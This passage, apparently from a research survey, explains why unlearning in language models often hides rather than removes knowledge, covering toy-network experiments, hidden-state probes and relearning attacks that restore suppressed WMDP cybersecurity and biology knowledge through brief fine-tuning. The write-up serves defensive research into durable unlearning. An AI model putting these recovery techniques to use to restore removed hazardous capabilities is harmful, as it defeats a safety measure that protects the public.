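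Lee and colleagues' result is stronger because the students matched the oracle over a broad sample of text, yet one of them still had a head start in relearning the skills. But the models were small, and the skills were broad ones that made up a large share of their training. The result also doesn't show where in the network the skills survived.

### A suppressed feature in a small network

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, looked for the surviving machinery in a network small enough to trace completely. The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Each input lists the strengths of 16 features. A feature is present 10% of the time, with a strength between 0.2 and 1, and is otherwise zero. The network computes

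$$h = Ex, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(Uh + b)$$

The encoder $E$ turns the 16 inputs $x$ into a hidden state $h$ of four numbers, and the decoder turns $h$ back into 16 outputs. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each output has its own row of weights in $U$ and its own constant, or bias, in $b$.

Sixteen features can't all have separate directions in four dimensions, so they must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. In the main experiment, Samanta and colleagues gave two features, A and B, exactly opposite directions. They froze the encoder, trained the decoder to reconstruct the inputs, and then added a penalty on the square of B's output.

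They measured detection with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that a random input containing B gets a higher B output than a random input without B, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means detection is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

After suppression, the average AUROC across 100 networks was 0.505. When Samanta and colleagues restored only B's old bias, the average rose to 0.815. In a separate group of 30 networks, detection started at 0.853, fell to 0.504 and rose again to 0.820.

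Changing one number, the bias, had such a large effect because B still raised its own score before the ReLU in all 100 networks. Training had pushed the score below zero, where the ReLU outputs zero. Suppose B at a strength of 0.8 adds 0.4 to the score, and A at the same strength subtracts 0.4. With a bias of $-0.6$, the scores are $-0.2$ for B and $-1.0$ for A, so both outputs are zero. With the old bias of $-0.1$, the scores are $0.3$ and $-0.5$, so only B produces an output.

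### Checking inputs that lack the feature

If an experimenter tests only inputs that contain B, any change that makes B's output larger might look like recovery. Samanta and colleagues therefore also tested inputs without B. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the networks with the restored bias detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B. The recovery was real but partial, and the networks' estimates of B's strength were still poor.

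They contrasted this with a repair that replaces the ReLU with the absolute value of the score. In the example above, it turns the scores of $-0.2$ and $-1.0$ into outputs of $0.2$ and $1.0$, so B's output is highest when only A is present. In the experiment, this repair raised B's output, but AUROC fell to 0.159. When an input contained just one of the two features, the network ranked A above B every time. B's output averaged 0.766 even for an empty input.

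Relearning tests on language models need a similar check. If a fine-tuned model again outputs "1969" when asked about the Moon landing, it should also be less likely to output "1969" when asked about other events.

A small output can still detect well. The penalty is 16 times as strong as B's share of the reconstruction loss, so the ideal output is 1/17 of B's normal output. This scaling would leave the ranking of inputs, and therefore AUROC, unchanged at 0.853. Training with the ReLU overshot and pushed most outputs to zero. When GELU, a smooth activation function, replaced the ReLU, training shrank the output but barely changed AUROC, which was 0.853 before suppression and 0.851 after.

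### Two features that share a direction

Editing the hidden state is an alternative to silencing the output, but A and B lie on the same axis, so deleting B's direction also deletes A. Samanta and colleagues prove how much separating two features costs. Let $u$ and $v$ be the directions of A and B, each of length one, and let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between them. A linear map $P$ that preserves A and removes B must satisfy $Pu = u$ and $Pv = 0$. Any such map has to stretch some vectors by a factor of at least

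$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}}$$

This factor is about 1.15 at $\rho = -0.5$, 2.3 at $-0.9$ and 7.1 at $-0.99$, so removing B exactly amplifies noise more as the directions get closer to opposite. At $\rho = -1$, no map works, because $u = -v$ gives $Pu = -Pv = 0$, which contradicts the requirement that $Pu = u$.

In the 30 networks, deleting B's direction reduced detection to chance but raised the error on A from 0.020 to 0.046. LEACE, an established method for erasing linearly readable information with little distortion, raised it to 0.044. Silencing B's output left the error on A unchanged, which shows why training that must preserve performance on A could suppress B at the output rather than in the hidden state.

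Networks can develop shared axes on their own. When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder learn its own directions, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 networks, and in 116 of 240 when A and B never appeared together.

Sharing an axis also limits recovery. An input with A at 0.3 contributes the same amount along the axis as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3. If their other features are also the same, no repaired decoder could distinguish the two inputs.

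### When the encoder can change

The frozen encoder guaranteed that the hidden state would survive, so the recovery above doesn't show that training tends to preserve it. Samanta and colleagues repeated the suppression with a trainable encoder, which can shrink B's contribution without changing A's. The table shows the results for different encoder learning rates, as fractions of the decoder's rate. The linear probe tests whether B can be detected from the hidden state.

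| Encoder learning rate | Length of B's direction | AUROC of linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 0.2000 | 0.867 |
| 0.01 | 0.1623 | 0.806 |
| 0.1 | 0.0126 | 0.528 |
| 1 | 0.0023 | 0.511 |

At the full rate, restoring B's old bias gave an AUROC of only 0.501. B's direction also shrank in networks where A and B started at right angles, so the effect did not require the shared axis.

Freezing only the first layer isn't enough to preserve detection. In networks with a trainable layer between a frozen encoder and the output, AUROC started at 0.787. After suppression, restoring the bias brought it to 0.538, and restoring B's output weights as well brought it to 0.688. Changes in the middle layer accounted for the remaining gap.

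Samanta and colleagues took networks that had learned to suppress B with a frozen encoder, unfroze the encoder, and trained them in three ways. Most of the pressure on the encoder came from the other outputs rather than from the penalty on B. The table also includes results from a nonlinear probe built from decision trees.

| Further training | Length of B's direction | Linear probe | Tree probe |
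|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| The 15 other outputs, with B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| The 15 other outputs, with B set to zero | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

B's own output was already zero for most inputs, and a ReLU that outputs zero passes back no gradient. Training on that output therefore changed little, as in the two-weight example, where unlearning stopped once the output reached zero. The error on the other 15 outputs could still fall, because B took up space in a crowded hidden state and interfered with their reconstructions.

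Samanta and colleagues express this cost as

$$L(v) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n} \, v^\top H v$$

where $L$ is the loss on the other outputs, $v$ is B's direction in the hidden state, $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of B's strength, and $n$ is 16. The matrix $H$ measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. If B's direction shifts another output by $c$ for each unit of B, that output's average squared error grows by $c^2\sigma_B^2$. Gradient descent can remove the extra error by shrinking $v$, but any part of $v$ that the other outputs ignore stays as it was. The formula assumes that B is independent of the other features and that the decoder's response is fixed, so it explains the direction of the effect rather than its exact course.

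With B set to zero, B's column in the encoder received no gradient. The linear probe still got worse because the other features moved.

The tree probe's score of 0.718 shows that even the strongly weakened B left a detectable trace, but the trace was fragile. When Samanta and colleagues added noise equal to 10% of the original hidden state's size, the probe's score fell to 0.506, whereas it still scored 0.915 on the networks from before suppression. They didn't compare relearning B with learning it in a network that had never encountered it, so the experiment doesn't show whether this trace would make B easier to relearn. In the two-weight example, the readout learns at a rate proportional to the internal feature. If the same holds here, a direction about a hundredth of its original length would help very little at first.

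Training on outputs can therefore weaken internal features if it can change the layers that form them and something in the loss penalizes them. The two-weight argument explains why a suppressed capability can survive, but it doesn't prove that it always will.

### From sixteen features to a language model

Samanta and colleagues don't claim that unlearning proceeds the same way in language models. Their features are independent and known in advance, while facts in a language model are related and spread over many layers. B also has its own output, which training can suppress without affecting anything else. A language model uses the token "1969" for every event of that year, so lowering that token's bias would damage many other answers.

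Some evidence suggests that language models similarly form knowledge and read it out in separate steps. *TULIP* (2026) took a hidden state from the middle of a model that had learned a fact and inserted it into an oracle that had not been trained on that fact. The oracle's remaining layers still produced the right answer. In these cases, the earlier layers had already formed the answer, and the later ones needed only general ability to express it. Output training that mainly changes the later layers would then resemble the experiments with a frozen encoder.

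Deeb and Roger's random birthdays fit the same pattern. They came back when unlearning could not change the layers that held them, but mostly did not when gradient difference could change every layer. Pretrained facts came back even when every layer could change, and so did Korean in Lee and colleagues' experiment. A trainable encoder is therefore not enough to remove knowledge from a language model.

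The difference may lie in how much the forgotten material interferes with everything else. The toy network packs 16 features into four numbers, and B appears at random alongside the others. Korean rarely appears in the middle of an English text, so the parts of the model that handle Korean seldom interfere with English predictions, and training does little to remove them. Typical retain sets leave out the forget topic, which makes them more like the toy experiment with B set to zero. No experiment has yet tested this explanation in a language model.

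Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, examined the hidden states of larger unlearned models. They begin with a proof that silent outputs and informative hidden states are compatible. If moving the final hidden state along a direction $v$ raises every token's score by the same amount, the probabilities don't change. More generally, let $\varepsilon$ be the largest change in any score per unit of movement along $v$, after subtracting whatever common shift makes this largest change smallest. If $S$ is the sensitive fact, $Z$ the next token, $C$ the preceding text and $\mu_S$ the average position along $v$ for each value of $S$, then

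$$I(S; Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2 \, \text{Var}(\mu_S)$$

The left side is the information the output reveals about the fact. It can be zero even while the hidden state still records the fact along $v$. The proof assumes that the rest of the hidden state's variation is independent of the fact. It shows that such a model can exist, but not that unlearning produces one.

To find out what unlearning does produce, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output matrix for each layer on 80% of the forget questions, then used it to generate answers to the other 20%. One question in their news data was about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. A seven-billion-parameter model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the new matrix at layer 28 produced the correct year, 2005. For most of the methods they tested, some hidden layers revealed more of the material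 to be forgotten than the output did, both on news articles and on TOFU's invented authors. The test also revealed much more in models unlearned with RMU than earlier linear probes had suggested, similar to how the decision trees found traces of B that a linear probe missed.

These scores are hard to interpret without the same test on an oracle, because the new matrix learns about the forget set as it is fitted. This could matter a lot on TOFU. Yang and Yeung found that a model retrained without the forgotten authors still had a loss of only 0.5 to 2 on answers about those authors, compared with about 8 on other questions it had never seen. Some answers are evidently easy to guess from the style of the data, so a probe could succeed without stored knowledge of the author.

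Reisizadeh and colleagues also tested whether the information in the hidden states matters for relearning. They added a penalty to NPO that made the forgotten answers harder for such probes to read, then fine-tuned the models on a small part of the forget set for 75 steps. On news articles, the overlap between the model's text and the original articles returned to 26.8 with the penalty and 41.5 without it. On TOFU, the score after relearning was 20.4 with or without the penalty.

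## Why fine-tuning first reverses changes in high-variance directions

Fine-tuning reverses some parts of an unlearning change faster than others, and Xiao and colleagues attribute this to variance. In their account, unlearning moves hidden states mostly along the dominant principal components, the directions in which the states vary most from token to token, and relearning moves them back along those components first. If so, recovery takes little fine-tuning partly because existing methods mostly change the dominant components. A method that changed the minor components instead should be harder to reverse.

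### Change and recovery along each component

Xiao and colleagues ran a forget set based on WMDP's cybersecurity questions through Llama-3.1-8B. At each of the 32 layers, they recorded the vector of 4,096 numbers that the feed-forward part adds to the hidden state. They computed the principal components of these vectors in the original model and used the same components to describe later versions of it.

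Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be the vectors for the same token in the original, unlearned and relearned models, and let $v_k$ be the $k$-th component. Then

$$\text{Change}_k = \frac{|(h_u - h_o) \cdot v_k|}{\sum_j |(h_u - h_o) \cdot v_j|}, \qquad \text{Recovery}_k = \frac{(h_u - h_r) \cdot v_k}{(h_u - h_o) \cdot v_k}$$

The change ratio is the share of the total movement that lies along component $k$. The recovery ratio is 0 if relearning reverses none of the change and 1 if it reverses all of it. If unlearning lowers a value from 10 to 2 and relearning raises it to 9, the recovery ratio is $(2-9)/(2-10)$, or about 0.88.

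A few components accounted for most of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B. Unlearning with gradient ascent produced the largest changes along these components. Relearning on part of the forget set, as in Deeb and Roger's test, often reversed more than 90% of the change along them, but much less of the change along the minor components. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern when they used NPO and RMU, when they used a forget set a quarter of the size, and when they trained only small add-on matrices.

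A change ratio describes one component at a time, so it can miss a change spread across many components. A shift of length 10, divided evenly among 4,096 components, moves each by only $10/\sqrt{4{,}096}$, or about 0.16.

### Where the variance enters

A single linear readout shows why variance should affect speed. Suppose unlearning has changed the readout by $e_k$ along component $k$, and let $a_k$ be the hidden state's value along that component, with an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma_k^2$. The output is then wrong by $\sum_k e_k a_k$. Principal components are uncorrelated, so half the average squared error is

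$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k \sigma_k^2 e_k^2$$

The gradient along component $k$ is $\sigma_k^2 e_k$. With a step size of $c$, each step of relearning multiplies the remaining change by $1 - c\sigma_k^2$. After $T$ steps, the fraction left is $(1 - c\sigma_k^2)^T$, which is close to $\exp(-c\sigma_k^2 T)$ when $c\sigma_k^2$ is small. The fraction recovered is therefore

$$\text{Recovery}_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

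If $c\sigma_k^2$ is 0.5, ten steps recover about 99% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, $c\sigma_k^2$ is 0.005, so ten steps recover about 5%, and reaching 99% takes roughly 920 steps, about a hundred times as many.

Xiao and colleagues derive this formula for hidden states rather than for a readout. For unlearning, they derive that the typical movement along a component is proportional to $\sigma_k$, so movement along a component with a hundredth of the variance would be a tenth as large. Most of the change from unlearning would therefore be in the high-variance components, which relearning reverses fastest.

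By itself, the formula describes a delay. Given enough steps, relearning would reverse the change along any component that varies at all. Xiao and colleagues add a second argument for why minor components might stay changed even after long training. It depends on how much of the variation along a component is shared by examples on the same topic. If that share is $\rho$ and each training batch has $B$ examples, the useful part of the gradient is larger than the noise by a factor of about

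$$\sqrt{\frac{B\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

With 16 examples, this factor is 12 when $\rho$ is 0.9 and 0.4 when $\rho$ is 0.01. Training on some facts would then repair what they share with other facts, but the details particular to each fact would average out. This argument concerns recovering facts missing from the relearning data. It doesn't show that a model would need as much training as an oracle to relearn the facts from examples of them.

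### When the formula should hold

The derivation assumes that training is nearly linear, so that small changes to the weights produce proportional changes in the hidden states, and the ratio between them stays about the same throughout training. This assumption is more plausible for mild unlearning than for Xu and colleagues' irreversible runs. In those runs, relearning did not restore the dominant direction, contrary to the formula.

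The relearning data must also share the dominant directions of the forget set. This is a reasonable assumption when both cover the same topic, as when researchers split one set of facts in two. Unrelated text might vary little along the forget set's dominant directions, and the formula would then give slow recovery along them.

For RMU, the derivation also assumes that the target vector is small compared with the variation along the dominant components. Li and colleagues deliberately chose a long target, so the measurements on RMU models are stronger evidence for the pattern than the proof is.

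### Filtering out what facts have in common

The formula suggests testing whether forgetting lasts longer when unlearning avoids the dominant directions. Sondej and Yang (2025) had already proposed a similar method for a different reason. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, they argue that unlearning damages representations that many facts share, and that fine-tuning repairs them because those representations also appear in the new training data.

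They illustrate the overlap with facts about capitals, using a model with about a billion parameters. The weight update for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for Madrid as the capital of Spain, but only 0.16 with the update for the Paris sentence in Russian. The update therefore depended more on the form of the English sentence than on the fact about France.

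A readout with three inputs shows how this overlap could lead to recovery. The hidden state is $(5, 1, 0)$ for France and $(5, 0, 1)$ for Spain, where the first number encodes what the two sentences share. Subtracting $(5, 1, 0)$ from the readout lowers the output for France by 26 and the output for Spain by 25. Training on Spain alone until its output is back to normal adds $\frac{25}{26}(5, 0, 1)$ to the readout. This also raises the output for France by about 24, which reverses 92% of its loss. If unlearning had instead subtracted $(0, 26, 0)$, the output for France would have fallen by the same 26, but the output for Spain would have stayed normal, so training on Spain would not have changed the readout.

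CIR aims for an update of this narrower kind. In ordinary training, the update to a weight matrix is the gradient at its output, $g$, multiplied by the activation at its input, $a$. CIR first removes the common directions from both:

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,(P_g\, g)(P_a\, a)^\top$$

$P_a$ removes the average activation and the first 24 principal components of the activations, and $P_g$ does the same for the gradients with 36 components. Sondej and Yang compute the components from the forget set and update them after every pass through it. They treat common directions as irrelevant to a particular fact. They warn that this works less well for general tendencies, such as deceptiveness, because the directions behind those tendencies may be common.

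They pair CIR with a loss called MLP Breaking. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a layer's feed-forward part. The loss pushes the MLP's output on forget data toward a right angle with its original output, as circuit breakers do for the whole hidden state, but it uses a dot product instead of a cosine. A network can lower the cosine by adding a long perpendicular vector. Adding $(-40, 30)$ to $(3, 4)$ cuts the cosine with the original from 1 to about 0.1, but the dot product stays at 25 because the sum still contains the whole original vector.

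Sondej and Yang also compared 50 unlearning runs and found that forgetting survived a relearning attack if it happened before the loss on retain data had risen by 0.1%. Later forgetting was usually reversible. They chose 0.1% by trial and error as the highest threshold at which this pattern held, so the exact figure is less informative than the trend. The trend may help explain the poor results in Deeb and Roger's tests, which allowed a 5% loss of retained accuracy.

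Sondej and Yang report that, after relearning, CIR had lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions 80 times as much as circuit breakers had. The ratio is so large because circuit breakers had almost no effect. Llama-3.1-8B scores about 64% on these questions, so even a fall to the 25% expected from guessing would be a drop of 39 points, and one-eightieth of that is about half a point. The accuracy figures in Xiao and colleagues' later comparison are easier to interpret.

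### Moving the loss to minor components

Minor-component unlearning, or MCU, is the method that Xiao and colleagues built on their own account. Where CIR filters the weight updates, MCU filters the hidden states inside the loss. It removes the average direction and the first few principal components before comparing the new state with the old one. For MLP Breaking, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \max\left(0, \; \frac{P h_\theta \cdot P h_o}{\|P h_o\|^2}\right)$$

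where $P$ removes the chosen directions, 32 of them for the cybersecurity questions. The model can keep the dominant part of its old state without any penalty, so training has to change the rest.

The table shows accuracy on held-out WMDP cybersecurity questions before and after relearning on the other questions. Accuracy here is the average probability the model assigns to the correct option. The original model scored 57.6%.

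| Method | Without MCU | With MCU | Relearning gain in points, without and with MCU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 28.8% → 53.9% | 26.0, 25.1 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 26.0% → 52.0% | 28.4, 26.0 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% → 50.5% | 31.7% → 43.3% | 22.5, 11.6 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 25.9% → 31.6% | 17.0, 5.7 |

MCU did little by itself on this dataset. CIR did much more, lowering accuracy after relearning from 55.8% to 37.2% for MLP Breaking while leaving general ability almost intact. MCU helped RMU more on the dates of 20th-century events, where it cut the gain from 31.4 to 24.1 points without CIR.

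The fall in the accuracy gain from relearning, from 17.0 to 5.7 points, overstates what MCU added to CIR. Half of the fall occurs because the model with MCU started from a higher accuracy, while the model without it had dropped below the 25% expected from guessing. The other half, 5.6 points, is a real difference in accuracy after relearning. Xiao and colleagues checked this by comparing models with nearly equal accuracy before relearning. After relearning, the models without MCU scored 38.9% on cybersecurity and 29.6% on biology, while those with MCU scored 32.6% and 25.4%.

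In the same comparison, the cybersecurity model needed 208 unlearning steps with MCU and 96 without it. This fits the variance explanation, because directions that are slow to recover should also be slow to unlearn.

Each test set contained only a fifth of the questions, about 41 on cybersecurity and 29 on biology, so a difference of two or three points is weak evidence. Some of the recovery may also come from guessing the longest option. In a sample of only 28 cybersecurity questions, Sondej and Yang found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of those on which relearning raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the others.

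### What the interventions say about variance

The best evidence that the choice of directions matters is a control experiment by Xiao and colleagues. Using MLP Breaking with CIR, they removed either the top 32 directions, 32 middle directions or 32 random directions from the loss. Accuracy on cybersecurity after relearning was 31.6% for the top directions, 36.9% for the middle ones and 37.6% for the random ones, compared with 37.2% when nothing was removed. Only removing the top directions helped. The order was the same on biology, with smaller differences.

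They also tried an attack that trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's internal activations on the relearning facts. An attacker with the original model could simply use it, but the experiment directly tests whether restoring activations for some facts restores them for others. Accuracy on the held-out cybersecurity questions returned to 58.6% after unlearning with gradient ascent, to 35.8% after MLP Breaking with CIR, and to 28.7% when they had added MCU. This suggests that restoring some facts' activations also restored others' after gradient ascent, but mostly failed to do so with MCU.

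MCU may work much better with CIR partly because recovery depends on the variance of both the inputs and the output gradients. Xiao and colleagues estimate the speed of recovery in a linear layer from the product of the two. MCU changes only how the loss depends on the outputs, so its updates still pass through inputs that many facts share. CIR filters both the inputs and the gradients. This explains why MCU is weak without CIR, but not why it adds anything to CIR, which already filters the gradients.

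RMU shows that a change along minor components can still be easy to reverse. A target chosen without regard to the principal components would typically have only $32/4{,}096$, or 0.8%, of its squared length in the top 32. The large vector that RMU adds to the hidden state therefore lies mostly along minor components, yet Łucki and colleagues could cancel it with one direction per layer. The original hidden states barely varied along this vector, but it appears in nearly every forget example after unlearning, so training on any of these examples can reduce it for all of them. The change seems to be easy to reverse because so many examples share it, regardless of how little the original states varied along it.

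A simple division into dominant and minor components doesn't easily explain the measurements on CIR models either. Their changes were still concentrated in the dominant components, and relearning still restored those first, yet the models recovered much less of the forgotten knowledge. Sharpness-aware training optimizes for weights around which the loss is flat. Adding it to MLP Breaking with CIR lowered cybersecurity accuracy after relearning to 28.5%, which is lower than with MCU, but MCU did better on biology and historical dates.

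Sondej and Yang's explanation fits these cases more easily because it concerns what the forgotten facts share with the relearning data. Variance is a useful proxy for this overlap when the highest-variance directions are also the most widely shared. *RepSelect* (2026) similarly attributes lasting unlearning to the selectivity of updates rather than their strength. It confines updates to low-variance directions specific to the forget set, and reports a 4 to 40 times larger reduction in the probability of the forgotten answers after relearning than the best competing methods, across three model families.

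Training the model again on the held-out facts themselves would help separate the two explanations. Recovery along minor components should still be slow if variance sets the speed, but it could be fast if sharing matters, because the training data would now contain the details particular to each fact. The experiment would need an oracle for comparison.

### Flattening the update

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, changed the optimizer instead of the loss. Most unlearning uses AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight separately. Their method treats each weight matrix as a whole. It splits the gradient into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength called a singular value:

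$$G = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \Delta W = -\eta \sum_i u_i v_i^\top$$

The spectral update keeps the gradient's singular directions but gives them all the same strength. If a gradient has singular values of 10 and 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far along the first direction as along the second, while the spectral update moves them equally far along both. Choi and colleagues approximate this update with existing optimizers because computing the exact singular value decomposition at every step would be too slow.

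They derive the rule from the fact that transformers normalize hidden states to a fixed length before most weight matrices process them. A natural measure of a weight change $\Delta W$ is then the largest output change it can cause for an input of fixed length, which is proportional to the largest singular value of $\Delta W$. For any matrix $M$ whose largest singular value is 1, each $u_i^\top M v_i$ is at most 1, so the overlap with the gradient, $\sum_i s_i\, u_i^\top M v_i$, is at most $\sum_i s_i$. The matrix $\sum_i u_i v_i^\top$ reaches this limit, so its negative is the direction of steepest descent under that measure.

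To test relearning, they unlearned 10% of TOFU and then fine-tuned each model on a random tenth of the forgotten material. They measured how much of an answer's opening the model needed to reproduce the rest. With gradient difference, NPO and RMU, spectral updates left less text extractable after relearning than AdamW did. Spectral NPO stayed close to the oracle throughout.

Part of this advantage may have existed before relearning, since the spectral models in the wider comparison already had less extractable text immediately after unlearning. The models also learned TOFU's facts through fine-tuning, and such facts may be easier to remove than pretrained knowledge.

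These results are compatible with the variance account. Directions that many examples share probably produce the largest singular values, so flattening these values gives weaker, more specific directions a larger share of the update. But Choi and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that Spectral RMU moved hidden states on forget data farther than RMU with AdamW did, and a longer shift may take more fine-tuning to undo. They measured the total distance in each part of the network, which doesn't show how much of the shift lay along minor components.

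Under the variance formula, distance should matter little in the dominant directions. The remaining change shrinks by a constant factor at every step, so doubling the initial shift adds only $\ln 2 / (c\sigma_k^2)$ steps before the same distance remains. That is about 1.4 steps when $c\sigma_k^2$ is 0.5, and about 139 when it is 0.005. Relearning could behave differently with an optimizer such as AdamW, which rescales the steps and may cover distance at a steadier rate. Comparing spectral and AdamW models that have moved equally far would help to show whether the size of the change is enough to explain why the spectral models relearn more slowly. If they were still slower, the direction of the change would matter.

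## Why data without the forgotten facts can bring them back

A model cannot learn a fact from text that leaves it out, so if the fact returns after fine-tuning on such text, as happened in Deeb and Roger's tests, it must have come from the weights. Ten examples of general biology were enough to restore most of what RMU had suppressed, and image classifiers can regain forgotten examples after fine-tuning on retain data alone. It is less clear what the new text must have in common with a fact to restore it. Researchers have proposed three answers, which make different predictions for a model that has unlearned the year of the first Moon landing.

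| What the text must share | Text that should restore "1969" | Text that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | An article on the Apollo program without the year | "The first ascent of Everest took place in 1953" |
| Correlated tokens | Any text with the words that used to come before the year | An Apollo article that avoids those words |
| Sentence form | "The first ascent of Everest took place in 1953" | An Apollo article in different wording |

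### Recovering names from their neighbors

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) were the first to clearly state the correlation answer, in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small open model, unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors. Then they fine-tuned it on questions and answers that mentioned only one book by each author, and asked it for the others. One author had written "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". After about 30 steps on text that mentioned only the first title, the model produced the second. After 48 steps it had overfitted and answered "Promise by the River Algiers".

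More than 70% of these attempts succeeded when unlearning had been light. As a control, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the original Phi-1.5, which had never learned about the authors, on the same text, and it never named a missing book.

A Llama-2 model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books showed the same effect. When asked which character defends the rights of house-elves, it answered "Emily". After researchers fine-tuned it on excerpts with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed, it answered "Hermione Granger".

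To explain these results, they tested a simpler case. They trained Llama-2-7b to memorize lists of common English first names, in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared a set number of times. They then made the model unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair, and retrained it on the lists cut off at "Anthony", so the pair never appeared in the retraining data. The table shows how often the model then produced the pair.

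| Relearning steps | Pair appeared once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

As "Anthony" became more likely again, "Mark" did too, although no training step had rewarded "Mark". Unlearning had made both names less likely without breaking the link between them. Recovery was easier when that link was stronger.

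A further test shows that the surrounding text matters as well as the correlated token. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, but Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so only 9% of the time, no more often than gibberish did. Lists of English women's names, which presumably lacked "Anthony" but looked like the forgotten lists, did so 20% of the time. The experiments with books and characters can't distinguish between the three answers, because the relearning text shared its topic, its vocabulary and often its form with the forgotten material.

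### The case for topic

*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of topic more directly, with a benchmark that sorts relearning text by how close it is to the forgotten material. For Harry Potter, the close text described Harry, the middle text covered wizards and magic in general, and the distant text was "Lorem ipsum", a Latin-like filler. None of these texts was meant to answer the test questions.

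The score is the share of the original model's answer that reappears, in the same order, in the new answer. These are the results for models unlearned with NPO:

| Forgotten material | After unlearning | Close text | Middle text | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| WMDP | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Famous people | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Hu and colleagues concluded that more relevant text tends to restore more of the forgotten knowledge. The last row fits this poorly because the middle text for famous people, which was about car brands, restored slightly more than text about films and celebrities did.

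Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in BLUR's comparison. The models made one pass through each text, so longer texts gave them more gradient steps. When they gave every text the same number of steps and recorded the best score during training, most of the advantage of close text disappeared. On Harry Potter, even the filler did about as well as the other two texts.

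### Same author or same question

Yoon and colleagues then tested the effects of topic and form separately. They started with a version of Llama-2-7b-chat that could answer questions about TOFU's authors and made it unlearn ten of them. The test questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as a birthplace and birth date. One relearning set contained all the other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born or which prizes they had won. The other contained questions in the same form as the test questions, but about different authors.

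They measured similarity of form by counting the single-character edits that turn one sentence into another:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of edits and $|s|$ the length of a sentence. For instance, "born in 1969" and "born in 1975" have 12 characters each and differ by two edits, so their similarity is 0.83. The average similarity to the test set was 0.45 for the questions of the same form and 0.23 for those about the same authors. Two measures based on grammar ranked the sets the same way.

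The table shows the share of names that came back in one of the comparisons.

| Relearning steps | Same authors, other questions | Other authors, same question |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

With ten authors to identify, the difference between 70% and 80% is one name, but the gap between the columns is too large to be noise. Data with a shared form also restored more than data with a shared topic after NPO and after SCRUB, which trains a model away from its old outputs on the forget set and towards them on the retain set. As a control, Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned an oracle that had never seen the ten authors. It scored zero with both relearning sets, so neither set could have taught the names.

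The result in the first column is surprising because those questions contain the authors' names. However, the name usually comes before the details in those questions, while in the test the model must produce the name from the details. This matches the case of "Anthony Mark", where recovery depended on retraining what came before the missing word. Here, the opening of an answer, "The full name of the author is", corresponds to "Anthony". Sentence form can therefore be seen as a special case of correlated tokens, where the tokens are stock phrases shared by many answers.

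A second experiment tested knowledge learned in pretraining. After Llama-2-7b had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned it on similar questions about other stories, such as one about Gandalf's signature spell. Its answers about Harry Potter improved greatly. Fine-tuning on passages about Harry Potter had little effect, although the passages contained answers to five of the ten test questions. This evidence is weaker because some scores rose above those of the original model, which suggests that practice at answering questions accounted for part of the gain.

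### How suppression attaches to a sentence form

Yoon and colleagues' explanation has four steps.

1. Unlearning lowers the probability of every token in a forgotten answer, including its stock phrases.
2. The phrases recur across many answers, so the updates against them add up. Each name appears in few answers, and the updates against it get less reinforcement.
3. The model stops producing the opening phrase and therefore never reaches the name.
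4. Fine-tuning on another author's name question restores the phrase, and the old name follows.

In a test of the third step, the model was given the opening of each answer, up to the word before the name. It completed about 90% of the names, even though unlearning had stopped it from answering the plain questions. Nobody had retrained it, so the names must still have been in the weights.

In the earlier example of France and Spain, training on one fact repaired another through what their hidden states shared. A similar readout shows why unlearning many questions at once concentrates the damage in the shared part. Let the hidden state for forgotten question $i$ be $c + e_i$, where $c$ is common to all questions of this form and $e_i$ belongs to one author. All these vectors have length one and are at right angles. Unlearning ten questions changes the readout $r$ by

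$$r \leftarrow r - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{10} (c + e_i) = r - 10\eta\, c - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{10} e_i$$

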